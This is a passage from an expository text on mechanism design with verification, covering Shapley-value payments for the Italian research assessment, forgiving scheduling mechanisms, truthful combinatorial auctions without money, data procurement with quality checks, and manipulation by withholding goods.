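The rule also lets an agent help another by misreporting, without losing anything itself. With the original numbers, suppose the second researcher rates both joint papers at zero. The university then assigns them to the first researcher and papers 6, 7 and 8 to the second. The second researcher still ends with 25.5, but the first ends with 26, because the second's declarations now imply that the second could reach only 25 alone. The university must provide the extra 0.5, which the two researchers can share.

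The agency's scores show that the joint papers are worth 8 each, but a rule without punishment cannot use the discrepancy against the second researcher. The collusion-resistant mechanisms in the previous section deter such favours by withholding payments. The ban on punishment therefore protects researchers who make honest mistakes, but it also allows some deliberate misreports.

### Mistakes and forgiving mechanisms

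*Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human, to forgive divine)* (Feige and Tennenholtz, 2011) makes the general case against harsh punishment. A theorist can set a penalty far larger than the harm a false report does, on the assumption that no rational agent will incur it. That assumption fails if agents are unsure of their own types. For example, someone who wants to run a program on a shared computer may not know how long it will take.

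They study a single machine that is available until a deadline. Each player has one job and only wants it to finish in time, and no money changes hands. If players know how long their jobs take, the scheduler can run the jobs with the shortest declared times first and stop each one when its declared time is up. A player who declares too little time has their job cut off, and declaring too much can only move the job later in the schedule. Telling the truth is therefore a dominant strategy, and as many jobs as possible finish.

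Players who are unsure behave differently. The owner of a short job adds a safety margin. The owner of a long job, who would not get a turn with an honest declaration, has nothing to lose by declaring a short time and hoping the job finishes within it. The machine may then start with the long jobs, cut them all off and finish nothing.

Feige and Tennenholtz show that even a little uncertainty about job lengths can greatly reduce the number of jobs that finish. Each job they consider has only two possible lengths, which differ by at most a factor of two. They prove that, for any scheduler, there are collections of n such jobs in which the number that could finish grows roughly like 2 to the power √(log n), while the expected number that do finish stays below a fixed limit. The loss occurs only when there is both uncertainty and strategic behaviour.

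They propose three requirements for players who can offer only a best estimate. A player's chance of success should be highest for an accurate report and fall as the error grows. Errors of the same size in either direction should be punished equally. The mechanism should otherwise punish errors as little as possible.

One of their mechanisms meets these requirements with a lottery. A job with declared length t runs with probability u/t, where u is the available time divided by the number of players still waiting. If it has not finished after t steps, it continues for one more step with probability t/(t + 2), and similar lotteries decide whether it gets any further steps. For example, a job that needs 9 steps finishes with probability u/9 if its owner declares 9. Declaring 10 lowers the probability to u/10, and so does declaring 8, since (u/8) × (8/10) = u/10.

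Greco and Scarcello build on this idea by allowing for mistakes by the verifier too, because every instrument has limited precision. They prove that small errors have small effects under their rule. Let D be the largest change that the errors could cause in the best total for any group and any selection of goods. Then the errors change no agent's utility by more than 3D. One D comes from the total without the agent. The other two come from the total with the agent, since the errors can affect both which goods are available and what they seem to be worth.

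In the eight-paper example, suppose every rating is off by at most 0.1. The university submits six papers, so D is at most 0.6 and each researcher's utility changes by at most 1.8. This bound is crude, but it shrinks as the errors shrink. If the university instead withheld payment from everyone whose rating was wrong, a researcher could lose as much for an error of 0.1 as for a lie.

The theorem limits the harm from errors, but it does not prove that an unsure agent should report its best estimate, because the truthfulness proof assumes that agents know their values.

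Errors by the verifier can also create a new conflict of interest. The surveyor in the previous section valued a room at 300 when it was worth 350 to the tenant. Greco and Scarcello's rule would charge that tenant 300 for the room, leaving a gain of 50. The tenant's bonus ξᵢ would also fall, but by at most 50. Tenants would therefore never have reason to object if the surveyor undervalued their own rooms, and they would often benefit. This conflict does not arise in the Italian case, where a researcher's money rises with the score.

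### Testing the assumptions

The rule depends on three assumptions about goods and the verifier.

The first assumption is that an agent values a bundle at the sum of the values of its goods. If some goods are worth more together, an optimal allocation may leave out a good that a smaller group needs. Suppose one agent can take two goods. It values a and b at 10 as a pair but at nothing separately, and it values c and d at 1 each. A second agent values a at 11 and wants nothing else. The best allocation gives a to the second agent and c and d to the first, for a total of 13. Because b is left out, the calculation uses 2 as the value the first agent could reach alone, when it could have reached 10. The first agent also adds 2 to the second agent's total, so the first agent's utility is 2.

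If the first agent instead claims to want only b, the mechanism allocates a and b, and the verifier can now establish that the pair is worth 10 to that agent. The agent contributes 10 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so lying raises its utility from 2 to 5 and the rule is no longer truthful.

The second assumption is that values follow from objective, measurable properties, such as a machine's speed. Greco and Scarcello also allow the limit on how many goods an agent can take to be private information, as when a machine's speed determines how many jobs it can finish before a deadline. The payments then use the verified limit. Objective measurement is much less plausible when flatmates divide rooms, since a surveyor cannot measure how much somebody likes the view.

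The Italian assessment falls between these cases. Lupia and colleagues note that peer review introduces a subjective element. This does not matter for dividing the money once the scores are known, but it makes the scores harder for authors to predict.

The third assumption is that verification is good-centric, meaning it also covers agents who did not receive the good. Suppose a single room is worth 10 to one person, who gets it, and 4 to another. The other person would contribute 4 if they joined first and nothing if they joined second, so the rule gives them 2. If their value for the room went unchecked, they could claim it was 9. They still wouldn't get the room, but they would receive 4.5. Good-centric verification would prevent this by establishing that their value is 4.

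The Italian assessment satisfies this assumption, but elsewhere it may be the hardest of the three to meet. An organiser usually sees how well people use what they were given, but rarely how well they would have used what went to others.

### Computing the payments

Standard matching algorithms find the best allocation quickly, even for a large university. The payments are harder to compute because the rule refers to every group of researchers, and n researchers form 2ⁿ groups.

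Greco and Scarcello prove that calculating the payments is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle of the kind described earlier. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Their proof starts from a known hard problem, counting the ways to pair every member of one set with a member of another when only certain pairs are allowed.

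Each allowed pair becomes an agent who can take two goods and values each member of the pair at 2. Every agent also values one special good at 1, and an additional agent wants only that good. If the pairs in a group do not overlap, each of their agents takes both members of its pair, and the additional agent contributes 1 by taking the special good. If any pairs overlap, one of their agents has room for the special good and takes it, so the additional agent contributes nothing. The additional agent's Shapley value therefore depends on how many sets of non-overlapping pairs there are of each size. Including nine copies of each pair makes it possible to separate these counts, much like reading the digits of a number.

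Greco and Scarcello offer two faster versions that use a random sample of groups:

| Version | Truthfulness | Budget balance |
|---|---|---|
| Median of several samples | dominant strategy, even if agents know the sample in advance | approximate, with high probability |
| The same, scaled to the correct total | only on average over the samples | exact if agents are truthful |

The first version stays truthful because reporting truthfully is best for each group in the sample. For any error ε, a large enough sample keeps the surplus or deficit within a fraction ε of the total value, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The second version scales the shares to remove this error, but an agent's report can then affect the scaling factor. The proof that this version is truthful on average has a gap. It assumes that the factor averages 1 because the unscaled shares add up to the right total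 on average, but the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

The university could avoid choosing between the two by drawing complete orders of joining at random, before seeing the reports, and paying each researcher their average contribution over those orders. Telling the truth would remain a dominant strategy for every possible draw, and the payments would balance exactly if the reports were truthful, because both properties hold for each order. The individual shares would still only approximate the Shapley value, so two equal researchers might get slightly different amounts.

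Later work looked for cases in which exact calculation is feasible. In *Structural Tractability of Shapley and Banzhaf Values in Allocation Games*, Greco, Lupia and Scarcello studied networks that link agents who want the same good, and found that the calculation takes polynomial time if the network is a tree or close to one (that is, if it has bounded treewidth). Their 2020 paper, *Coalitional games induced by matching problems*, reports that the calculation is also fast if at most two agents want any given good, as in the eight-paper example. Without such restrictions, the problem remains hard even if all the goods an agent wants have the same value.

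Real universities are often easier than the worst case, because many researchers have no co-authors among their colleagues. Greco's data for the University of Calabria contain 82 separate clusters of researchers linked by co-authorship. Fifty of them have only two or three members, and the largest has 27.

Lupia and colleagues use this to handle universities with thousands of researchers. They prove that unconnected clusters can be solved separately and that papers with a score of zero can be ignored. Researchers can also be treated separately if they could submit their best papers without reducing what their colleagues can achieve, in which case they get the value of those papers.

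For everyone else, the Shapley value lies between what the researcher adds to the whole university and what the researcher could reach alone. In the eight-paper example, these limits are 25 and 26. Lupia and colleagues obtain tighter limits by checking only the combinations of a researcher's direct co-authors. The upper and lower limits are often equal, which gives the exact value.

Narrow limits also reduce the amount of sampling. If a researcher's contribution to any group must lie within a range of width r, then

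m = ln(2/δ) · r² / (2ε²)

random samples, rounded up, are enough to estimate the average within ε, except with probability δ. A researcher whose contribution always lies between 25 and 26 needs only 265 samples for an estimate within 0.1 with 99% probability, however many colleagues there are. For Sapienza University of Rome, the largest case they tested, Lupia and colleagues approximated all the shares for 2011–2014 within 5% of the correct values, with 99% probability, in a matter of hours.

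These calculations use the agency's final scores for everybody, rather than the mixture of verified and declared values in Greco and Scarcello's rule. Lupia and colleagues write that no researcher could benefit from rating papers falsely for strategic reasons. That is correct if the others rate their papers accurately, but it can fail if they don't, as in the example with the overrated paper 7. Under the simpler division, truthful rating is therefore an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. The advantage of this division is that the shares always add up to the score the university actually received.

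Greco reported in 2016 that universities in Rome and Calabria were using parts of this work, and that efforts to extend it to the national assessment were continuing.

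## Auctions in which overbidding is caught

Greco and Scarcello's payment rule needs good-centric verification, which many organisers cannot carry out. Checking what each winner received reveals much less, but it makes payments unnecessary in some auctions.

### Licences for companies with stock to sell

*Combinatorial Auctions without Money* gives the example of a government that auctions licences to sell a product in various cities. The government has fixed the product's price, and each company already has stock in the cities, so a licence for a set of cities is worth the price times the number of items the company holds there. Only the company knows that number. After the auction, the government counts each winner's stock in the cities it won. A company can hide items from the inspectors but cannot show them items it doesn't have.

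Suppose the price is 1 and a company has 300 boxes of medicine in one city and 200 in another. If it bids 600 for the two cities and wins them, the inspectors will find only 500 boxes. It can safely bid 400, and it can claim anything it likes about cities it does not win, because nobody counts the stock there. In symbols, a bidder with true values v that declares z and wins the bundle S escapes detection only if

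z(S) ≤ v(S)

The model assumes that the penalty for overbidding, such as exclusion from future auctions, outweighs anything the bidder could gain. A stricter check would cover every bid, but the government would then have to inspect every company's stock in every city.

These are *combinatorial auctions*, in which bidders bid on bundles of goods. Unlike in earlier sections, a bundle need not be worth the sum of its parts. A *single-minded* bidder wants one particular bundle and has no use for anything that does not contain it. A *k-minded* bidder has a list of k bundles and wants one of them. The organiser wants to maximise total value. An auction has an *approximation ratio* of α if it always achieves at least 1/α of the maximum when bidders are truthful.

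Without payments or verification, no truthful auction with n bidders has an approximation ratio below n, even if it sells a single item and can use a lottery. Every bidder would make whichever bid gave it the best chance of winning, so in a truthful auction a bidder's chance cannot depend on its own bid. At least one bidder has a chance of 1/n or less, and that bidder may be the only one who values the item highly.

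### Bidders who want one bundle

In a truthful auction with money, a single-minded bidder faces a threshold that depends only on the other bids, like the second-highest bid in Vickrey's auction. It wins and pays the threshold if it bids more, and loses if it bids less. The payment only deters overbidding, so the government can drop it when an inspection catches overbids. Suppose the threshold is 7. A bidder that values the bundle at 5 would have to bid more than 7 to win it for free, and the inspection would expose the overbid. A bidder that values it at 10 wins anyway and has no reason to lie.

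The argument still works if bidders can lie about which bundle they want. A bidder who asks for only part of its bundle wins something worthless to it, and the inspection shows that its bid was too high. Asking for a larger bundle does not help either, because a truthful auction never sets a lower threshold for a larger bundle.

Conversely, a truthful auction without money must use thresholds. If a bidder could win with a bid of 6 but not with a bid of 8, a bidder with a value of 8 would bid 6, and the inspection would find nothing wrong. Any truthful auction with money for single-minded bidders can therefore be turned into a truthful auction without money, and vice versa, with the same approximation ratio. In particular, the government can choose the allocation with the highest total value, as VCG does, without charging anybody, so the budget balances.

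### Bidders who want one of two bundles

When a bidder wants either of two bundles, payments also help determine which one the bidder gets. Suppose a bidder values the first bundle at 10 and the second at 6, and the first costs 5 while the second is free. After payment, the bidder would gain 5 from the first and 6 from the second, so the auction assigns the second.

If the government drops the prices but keeps the allocation rule, the bidder prefers the first bundle and can get it by declaring values of 10 and 4. At those values, the first bundle is worth 5 more than its old price and the second only 4 more, so the auction assigns the bidder the first. The inspectors then find exactly the stock that the bidder declared, because its only lie was to underbid on the second bundle, which it did not win.

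Payments only have to stop a single-minded bidder from winning a bundle it values too little. Here they also give a bidder a reason to accept the bundle it likes less, which a check against overbidding cannot do.

*Combinatorial Auctions without Money* shows that when the lists of bundles are public, an auction with verification and no money is truthful exactly when its allocation rule is *k-monotone*. A rule is k-monotone if, for every bidder and all bids by the others, whenever the bidder wins S by declaring a, any declaration b with b(S) ≥ a(S) wins a bundle that b rates at least as highly as S. A similar condition applies when the lists are private.

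Ties aside, such a rule sets a threshold for each bundle and considers only the bundles whose declared values exceed their thresholds. The bidder gets whichever of these it values most. With thresholds of 5 and 0, the bidder in the example gets the first bundle, because 10 is more than 5. An auction with prices would compare each bundle's value minus its price, but here the thresholds only determine which bundles are available.

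To see why this is truthful, suppose a bidder lies and wins some bundle S. The bidder's declared value for S exceeded the threshold, and its true value is at least as high, since the inspection would otherwise expose the lie. A truthful bid would therefore also have exceeded the threshold, and the bidder would have received S or something it likes more.

The organiser has to give up some value in return. Suppose two bidders each want one of two goods, a and b, and both value a at 11 and b at 10. The best total is 21. An auction that guarantees more than 11/21 of the best total must give each bidder one good, so suppose the second bidder gets b. Now suppose the second bidder instead values a at 11 and b at 0. The best total is still 21, with a going to the second bidder and b to the first. But the auction cannot allocate the goods this way, because the second bidder in the first case could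 then get a by claiming that b was worthless, without overbidding on either good. The auction therefore achieves a total of at most 11.

As the two values get closer, the guarantee falls towards one half. No deterministic truthful auction without money can have a ratio below 2 in this model, even with unlimited computing time. VCG, which uses payments, would always reach the best total.

### A greedy auction without money

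A simple auction comes close to what is possible when there is one copy of each good. It sorts the bids on all bundles from highest to lowest and goes down the list. It accepts a bid if the bidder has not won anything yet and all the goods in the bundle are still available.

To see why this is truthful, suppose a bidder wins a bundle by lying. The bidder cannot have overbid on that bundle, so a truthful bid for it would come at least as early in the list. When that bid is reached, the bidder either has already won something it values at least as much or can still get the bundle.

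If no bidder wants a bundle of more than d goods, the approximation ratio is at most d + 1. Each accepted bid can block at most d bundles in the best allocation by taking goods they contain, and one more because the same bidder can win only once. None of these bundles is worth more than the accepted one, because the auction considers higher bids first. With m goods in total, the ratio is also at most m, because the best allocation contains at most m bundles and the auction always accepts the highest bid.

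Payments could not make this auction truthful without a check. Suppose one bidder values a at 10 and wants nothing else, and another wants either a or b:

| Second bidder's value for a | Second bidder's value for b | What the second bidder gets |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | a |
| 9 | 1 | b |

If these two types of second bidder exchanged reports, the first would lose 1 and the second would gain 8. Their combined gain is positive, so by the cycle condition no payments can prevent both lies. With verification, the second type cannot claim to value a at 11, because it would win a and be caught by the inspection. The first type has no reason to lie.

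The greedy auction does badly when one large bundle blocks many small ones. For example, a bid of 1.01 for all m goods beats m separate bids of 1. *Combinatorial Auctions without Money* shows that a randomised auction can avoid most of this loss. The organiser tosses a coin and either accepts only the highest bid or runs the greedy auction on bundles of at most √m goods. The expected total is then at least 1/(2√m + 2) of the best possible total. This auction is *universally truthful*, meaning that it is a deterministic truthful auction whichever way the coin lands, so bidders would have no reason to lie even if they knew the result of the toss.

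A deterministic auction would have to compare the large bundle with the small ones, so it would need to trust the highest bid. But it can check that bid only by accepting it. For this reason, the paper conjectures that no deterministic truthful auction without money can have a ratio much better than m. Its proofs cover only auctions that, like the greedy one, consider bids or bidders one at a time and never revise a decision. The ratio of such an auction is at least about d if it considers single bids, and at least about m/2 if it considers whole bidders. Randomised auctions cannot reach the best total either. Their ratio is at least 5/4 if universally truthful, and more than 1.09 if telling the truth only has to be best on average over the coin tosses.

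The paper also proposes a randomised auction with a ratio of k and no limit on computing time. It draws a number ℓ from 1 to k, considers only each bidder's ℓth-best bundle and finds the best allocation of those bundles. This auction is not truthful as described, because a bidder can change which of its bundles counts. If ℓ is 2, a bidder who values two bundles at 10 and 6 can declare 5 and 6, so that the bundle worth 10 counts as its second-best. It may then win that bundle without overbidding. If each bidder's list of bundles is public, the organiser can prevent this by numbering the bundles in advance.

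When there are several copies of each good, the organiser can use prices that nobody pays. Bidders take turns, and each gets the bundle it rates highest among those whose declared value is at least the sum of their goods' prices. The prices of the goods in that bundle then rise by a fixed factor. The starting price depends on the highest value any bidder has, so the organiser serves the highest bidder first and gives that bidder its favourite bundle. This way, the inspection covers the bid that set the prices. With b copies of each good, the ratio is of order b · m^(1/b).

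### Combining payments with the check

Krysta and Ventre (2015), in *Combinatorial auctions with verification are tractable*, studied auctions that use payments and can detect overbidding. Bidders can have any valuations, and the organiser learns about these by quoting prices and asking which bundle each bidder would buy. Krysta and Ventre constructed the first deterministic truthful auctions that run in polynomial time and come essentially as close to the best total value as any polynomial-time algorithm can, even one that knows all the true values. Whether such auctions exist without verification was a major open problem, even for bidders who want one of two bundles. Randomised auctions of this quality already existed, and verification let deterministic auctions match them.

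Their auctions are also greedy, and they used the cycle condition to prove them truthful. An earlier theorem by Allan Borodin and Brendan Lucier shows that, without verification, truthful greedy auctions with payments can have a ratio of order m even if nobody wants more than two goods. In the same situation, the greedy auction with verification and no money has a ratio of at most 3. In *The Power of Verification for Greedy Mechanism Design*, Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre (2018) looked for general conditions under which greedy auctions can be both truthful and efficient. They distinguished a weak check, which catches overbids on the winning bundle, from a strong one, which also catches overbids on any part of it.

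Verification closes a gap that is still large in auctions without it. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, reports that for general valuations over m goods, the best known deterministic truthful auctions have an approximation ratio of order m/log m, while algorithms that ignore incentives achieve order √m. For a million goods, these ratios are about 50,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

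| Method | Money | Check | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, unlimited computing time | yes | no | 1 |
| Best known deterministic auction, polynomial time | yes | no | order m/log m |
| Greedy auction | no | yes | at most d + 1, and at most m |
| Greedy auction with a coin toss | no | yes | order √m |
| Krysta and Ventre | yes | yes | essentially the best possible in polynomial time |

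Qiu also proved that the ratio m/log m is the best possible, up to a constant factor, for deterministic auctions in which truth is a dominant strategy and communication is polynomial in m. The result assumes that truthful bidders never lose by taking part and that the auction never pays them.

The lower bound depends on requiring a dominant strategy. In an auction with several rounds of messages, a bidder can react to earlier messages in ways that make no sense for any valuation, and a dominant strategy has to be best even against such behaviour. A weaker requirement is that truth is best as long as the other bidders behave as some valuation would lead them to. Nobody has found a comparable lower bound for general valuations under this weaker requirement.

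### How little the organiser has to check

The work on licence auctions starts from a check that seems practical and examines which auctions it makes truthful. Ceppi and colleagues start from allocation rules that payments can make truthful, and ask how much the organiser must check to drop the payments. The answer depends on which false reports are harmless, meaning the agent would never gain by making them. The rule a bidder faces depends on what the others bid, so a check that has to work for all possible bids can ignore only the false reports that are harmless under every rule that could arise.

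With two outcomes, this can be drawn on a plane. Suppose a bidder will get one of two bundles and values the first at 10 and the second at 6. If the horizontal axis shows the value of the second bundle and the vertical axis shows the value of the first, the bidder is at the point (6, 10). Payments can make a rule truthful only if the rule in effect charges some amount c more for the first bundle and assigns it to bidders who value it at least c more than the second. The boundary is a line that rises at 45 degrees. Bidders above it get the first bundle and those below it get the second. Changing c moves the line up or down without tilting it.

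The bidder prefers the first bundle by 4. If c is less than 4, the line passes below the bidder's point, (6, 10), and the bidder gets the first bundle and can't gain by lying. If c is more than 4, the line passes above that point, and the bidder gets the second bundle and would gain from any report above the line. Since the line can pass just above (6, 10), every report above the 45-degree line through that point is profitable under some rule, while reports below it are not profitable under any rule.

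The organiser therefore only has to catch reports that exaggerate the difference of 4. Declaring 10 for the first bundle and 4 for the second is harmful because it raises the difference to 6, even though it overbids on neither bundle. Declaring 10 and 8 overbids on the second bundle but does no harm, since it lowers the difference to 2.

If the bidder might also get nothing, overbids matter too, because they can win a bundle that the bidder would otherwise not get. A report is then harmless if it meets three conditions:

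- the first bundle's declared value is at most 10;
- the second bundle's declared value is at most 6;
- the first exceeds the second by at most 4.

A single-minded bidder only compares winning its bundle with winning nothing, so all underbids are harmless. This is why the inspection was enough for one bundle but not for two.

For two bundles, the check should establish that the bidder reported its less preferred bundle correctly and did not overbid on the preferred one. Ceppi and colleagues suggest checking for a correct report on the preferred bundle and no overbid on the other, but the lie in the example, 10 and 4, passes that check. A weaker check also works. The organiser can look for overbids on the bundle won and, if that is the bidder's preferred bundle, also check that the bidder did not exaggerate how much better it is than the other. In the licence auction, checking for exaggeration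 would mean counting stock in cities the company did not win.

The organiser can check even less if it takes the other bids into account. Suppose the highest bid for a single item is 9 and the next is 5. If the winner values the item at 7, it has overbid, but it would also have won with a truthful bid. The organiser needs to check only that the winner's value is at least 5.

Ferraioli, Serafino and Ventre (2016), in *What to Verify for Optimal Truthful Mechanisms without Money*, had asked the same question about placing facilities, such as libraries, near the people who use them. If people live along a street and must use the library they are assigned, two checks are enough to get the best placement. One catches people who claim to live closer to their assigned library than they do, and the other catches people who lie about which side of it they live on.

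Ceppi and colleagues use harmless reports to explain why. If someone lives between two libraries and prefers the one to the right, the only lie that can help them get it is a claim to live further to the right. The first check catches this lie if the claimed address is between their home and the library, and the second check catches it if the address is beyond the library. Ceppi and colleagues also extend the result to other rules that payments can make truthful, provided that each rule breaks ties consistently.

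### Why lotteries need more checking

A universally truthful auction is a random choice among deterministic ones, so the reports that are harmless in a deterministic auction are harmless here too. The organiser has to check much more if the auction is truthful only in expectation, because such an auction can offer lotteries.

Suppose the bidder with values of 10 and 6 declares 8 and 5. Neither declaration is an overbid, and the difference between them is 3 instead of 4, so the report is harmless in every deterministic auction. Now suppose the auction offers two lotteries. One gives a 50% chance of the first bundle, and the other gives a 90% chance of the second and costs 0.45 more.

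| Declared values | Value of the first lottery | Value of the second lottery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 (true) | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 and 5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 and 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.32 | 0.32 |

A truthful bidder gets the first lottery, because it values the second only 0.4 more. If the organiser drops the payments, the bidder can get the second lottery by declaring 8 and 5, which raises its expected value from 5 to 5.4.

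Declaring 8 and 4.8 does not help, because it reduces both values by the same proportion. The difference in value between any two lotteries shrinks by that proportion too, so the report can never make the bidder seem keener on an outcome than it is. Ceppi and colleagues prove that proportional reductions are the only harmless reports if the bidder might get nothing and values all its bundles differently. When getting nothing is not a possible outcome, adding the same amount to every value is also harmless.

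With two bundles and the option of getting nothing, the boundaries in a deterministic auction can only be horizontal, vertical or at 45 degrees in the plane. Lotteries allow a boundary at any angle, so for nearly every false report, some boundary separates it from the truth in a way that makes the lie profitable. The organiser would therefore have to catch even most underbids.

### Buying data of unknown quality

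Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, combine payments with a check in an auction where the bidders are sellers. A buyer wants data to estimate some quantity, such as the accuracy of an image classifier. Each seller has a cost c per sample and a noise level V, and the buyer knows neither. Lower noise means better data. With n samples, the estimation error is V/n, and the buyer wants to minimise

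β · V/n + p · n

where p is the price per sample and β measures how much the buyer cares about accuracy.

Each seller reports a price p and a noise level Ṽ. The auction then works as follows:

1. Each seller's score is p · Ṽ, the price of a fixed amount of information.
2. The seller with the lowest score wins. Let s be the lowest score among the others.
3. The buyer orders n = Ṽ · √(β/s) samples and agrees to pay s/Ṽ for each.
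4. After delivery, the buyer measures the noise. If it is higher than Ṽ, the buyer pays nothing, and the seller still bears the cost of providing the data.

The total payment is √(β · s), which does not depend on the winner's own report. As in Vickrey's auction, the winner cannot raise its payment by asking for a higher price. Without the check, however, a seller could improve its score and deliver fewer samples for the same money by claiming better data.

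For example, let β be 10,000. Seller A has a cost of 1 and noise of 2, and seller B has a cost of 0.5 and noise of 8. With truthful reports, their scores are 2 and 4, so A wins and receives 200 in total. The table shows how A's profit depends on the noise it reports if B is truthful and A reports its true cost:

| Noise A reports | Samples ordered | A's cost | Profit without a check | Profit with an exact check |
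|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | −50 |
| 2 (true) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 |

If the buyer can measure the noise exactly, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. A seller that understates its noise is not paid if it wins, and one that overstates it has to deliver more samples for the same total payment. The seller can still lie about its price, but this matters only if it changes who wins. A seller that reports its noise truthfully profits from winning exactly when its true score, c · V, is below the best competing score, and reporting its price truthfully makes it win in exactly those cases.

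The buyer in this auction can check quality but not cost. The payment rule gives sellers no reason to lie about cost, and the check deters them from exaggerating quality.

In practice, the buyer has to estimate the noise from the samples it receives, and the estimate may be too high. If the buyer rejects data whenever the measured variance exceeds the reported one, a truthful seller fails about half the time. Seller A would then receive 200 only half the time but always spend 100, so it would earn nothing on average. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a lenient test, which rejects the data only if the noise is clearly higher than reported.

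When the test is imperfect, reporting truthfully is no longer exactly the best strategy. A seller may want to report slightly more noise than it has, to reduce the chance of failing the test, and ask for a slightly higher price to compensate for the remaining risk. Hu and colleagues prove that such a report is nearly optimal whatever the other sellers report, and that both adjustments shrink towards zero as the buyer orders more samples. If the measured noise concentrates around the true value at the usual statistical rate, the adjustments are at most of order √(log N / N), where N is the smallest number of samples the buyer might order.

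They also simulated ten sellers of human labels for images, who differed in how many independent labels they provided per image. Without a check, the seller they studied did best by exaggerating that number as much as possible. With a check, its best report was much closer to the truth. It did best to understate its quality considerably under the strict test, but only slightly under the lenient one. Its best report also approached the truth faster under the lenient test as the buyer put more weight on accuracy.

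## Hiding goods when no money can be paid

A researcher who hid a paper got nothing for it, because the agency paid only for submitted papers. But a hospital that keeps two patients out of a kidney exchange may be able to give each one a kidney from the other's donor, and a trader who leaves apples at home can eat them. In such cases, reporting truthfully has to be better for the agent than the outcome of the false report plus the private use of the hidden goods.

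### Withholding and destroying

Suppose an agent has the set of goods S and declares only S′, and let x(S′) be the bundle the mechanism leaves it with. If hidden goods keep their value, truth is a best response when

v(x(S)) ≥ v(x(S′) ∪ (S \ S′)) for every S′ ⊆ S

If the agent has to destroy the goods it doesn't declare, the condition is weaker:

v(x(S)) ≥ v(x(S′)) for every S′ ⊆ S

The economist Andrew Postlewaite distinguished these two forms of manipulation, withholding and destroying, in 1979. The eight papers fall under the second.

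For example, one trader has 10 apples and another has 10 pears, and each values a bundle at the number of apples times the number of pears. At competitive prices, each ends up with 5 of each fruit, worth 25. If the first trader hides 4 apples at home and brings only 6 to the market, they split those 6 apples and the 10 pears equally. The first trader then has 7 apples, including the 4 hidden ones, and 5 pears, worth 7 × 5 = 35. The second has 3 apples and 5 pears, worth 15. If the first trader had destroyed the 4 apples instead of hiding them, its bundle would also have been worth 15.

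Hiding also leaves beneficial trades unmade. If the first trader now exchanged one more apple for one more pear, the two bundles would be worth 36 and 16, which is better for both traders.

Postlewaite proved that every efficient and individually rational rule can be manipulated by withholding in some economy. Efficiency here means that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. William Thomson later showed that the result also holds when agents recover only part of what they hide, for instance because some spoils. Yi (1991), in *Manipulation via Withholding*, proved that neither result needs individual rationality. With full recovery, this is because an agent could hide and keep all its goods if a rule left it worse off than those goods would.

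Destroying goods is easier to prevent. Agents can gain from it at competitive prices, as when growers burn part of a harvest to raise the price of the rest, but Postlewaite showed that under some efficient and individually rational rules, no agent can gain this way. One such rule uses a reference basket, say one apple and one pear. It picks an efficient allocation that leaves every agent exactly as well off as if they had kept their own goods and received λ extra baskets, with the same λ for everyone.

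Suppose an agent could gain under this rule by destroying some of its goods. It would start with less, so it could end up better off only if λ were larger. But a larger λ makes everybody else better off too. Everyone would then gain from fewer goods, which is impossible if the original allocation was efficient.

The same rule doesn't stop withholding. In the example, the rule also gives each trader 25 if both are truthful. If the first trader destroys 4 apples, it ends with a bundle worth about 12, but if it hides them and eats them later, it ends with about 30.

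### Goods that cannot be divided

Withholding remains a problem even if the organiser knows exactly what every good is worth to everybody. Suppose one household owns two chairs, another owns a table and a lamp, and they can swap but not pay:

| | Each chair | Table | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first household | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Value to the second household | 4 | 5 | 3 |

If the first household hides a chair, the only efficient outcome that leaves neither household worse off is a swap of the other chair for the lamp. The second household won't give up its table for one chair. The first household ends with the lamp and the hidden chair, worth 6. If instead the second household hides its lamp, the only such outcome is a swap of both chairs for the table, which leaves the second household with the chairs and the hidden lamp, worth 11.

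When neither household hides anything, a truthful rule must therefore give the first household goods worth at least 6 to it and the second household goods worth at least 11 to it. All four goods together are worth 16 to the second household, so it can give up goods worth at most 5 to it, which means at most one good. But no single good is worth more than 5 to the first household, which is less than the 6 it must get. So no efficient rule can stop both households from hiding goods.

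In *Manipulation via endowments in exchange markets with indivisible goods*, Atlamaz and Klaus (2006) proved this impossibility for such markets in general. With two agents, they found that efficient and individually rational rules can be immune to destroying goods if preferences are separable and responsive, but no such rule exists if preferences are only required to be separable. Roughly, separability means that an agent's other goods don't affect whether it wants a particular good, and responsiveness means that they don't affect which of two goods it would rather add.

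They also considered agents who give some of their goods to another agent before trading. Some efficient and individually rational rules are immune to such transfers when there are two agents, but none are when there are more, even if preferences are separable.

One way around these results is to require less than a dominant strategy. In *Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Andrew Postlewaite study a designer who doesn't know what the agents own and so might promise goods that don't exist. In their model, the messages an agent can send may depend on its own goods, but the rule that turns messages into outcomes cannot depend on what anyone really owns. An agent can then understate its goods but not exaggerate them, since it could be asked to show them. They look for mechanisms whose *Nash equilibria* give the desired outcomes. In a Nash equilibrium,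 each agent's message is the best it can send given the messages the others actually send. This approach assumes that agents know a good deal about each other.

### Hospitals that hide patients

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, two such patient-donor pairs swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Larger exchanges are possible but harder to organise, because all the operations usually take place at the same time.

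Hospitals began to behave strategically as exchanges grew to cover many of them. In *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, Ashlagi and Roth (2014) report that some American hospitals matched their easy pairs internally and enrolled only the hard ones. Michael Rees, who directed one of the exchange networks, told Ashlagi and Roth that "competing matches at home centers is becoming a real problem".

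In *Mix and Match*, Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues (2015) model this as a problem of hidden goods. Each hospital has a set of pairs that only it knows about, and wants as many of its own patients as possible to get a kidney. It can hide pairs but not invent them, and medical tests show which pairs can swap. After the exchange chooses its swaps, the hospital can arrange more swaps among the pairs it hid and any of its pairs the exchange left out. A mechanism is truthful if no hospital can get kidneys for more of its patients, counting both stages, by hiding pairs.

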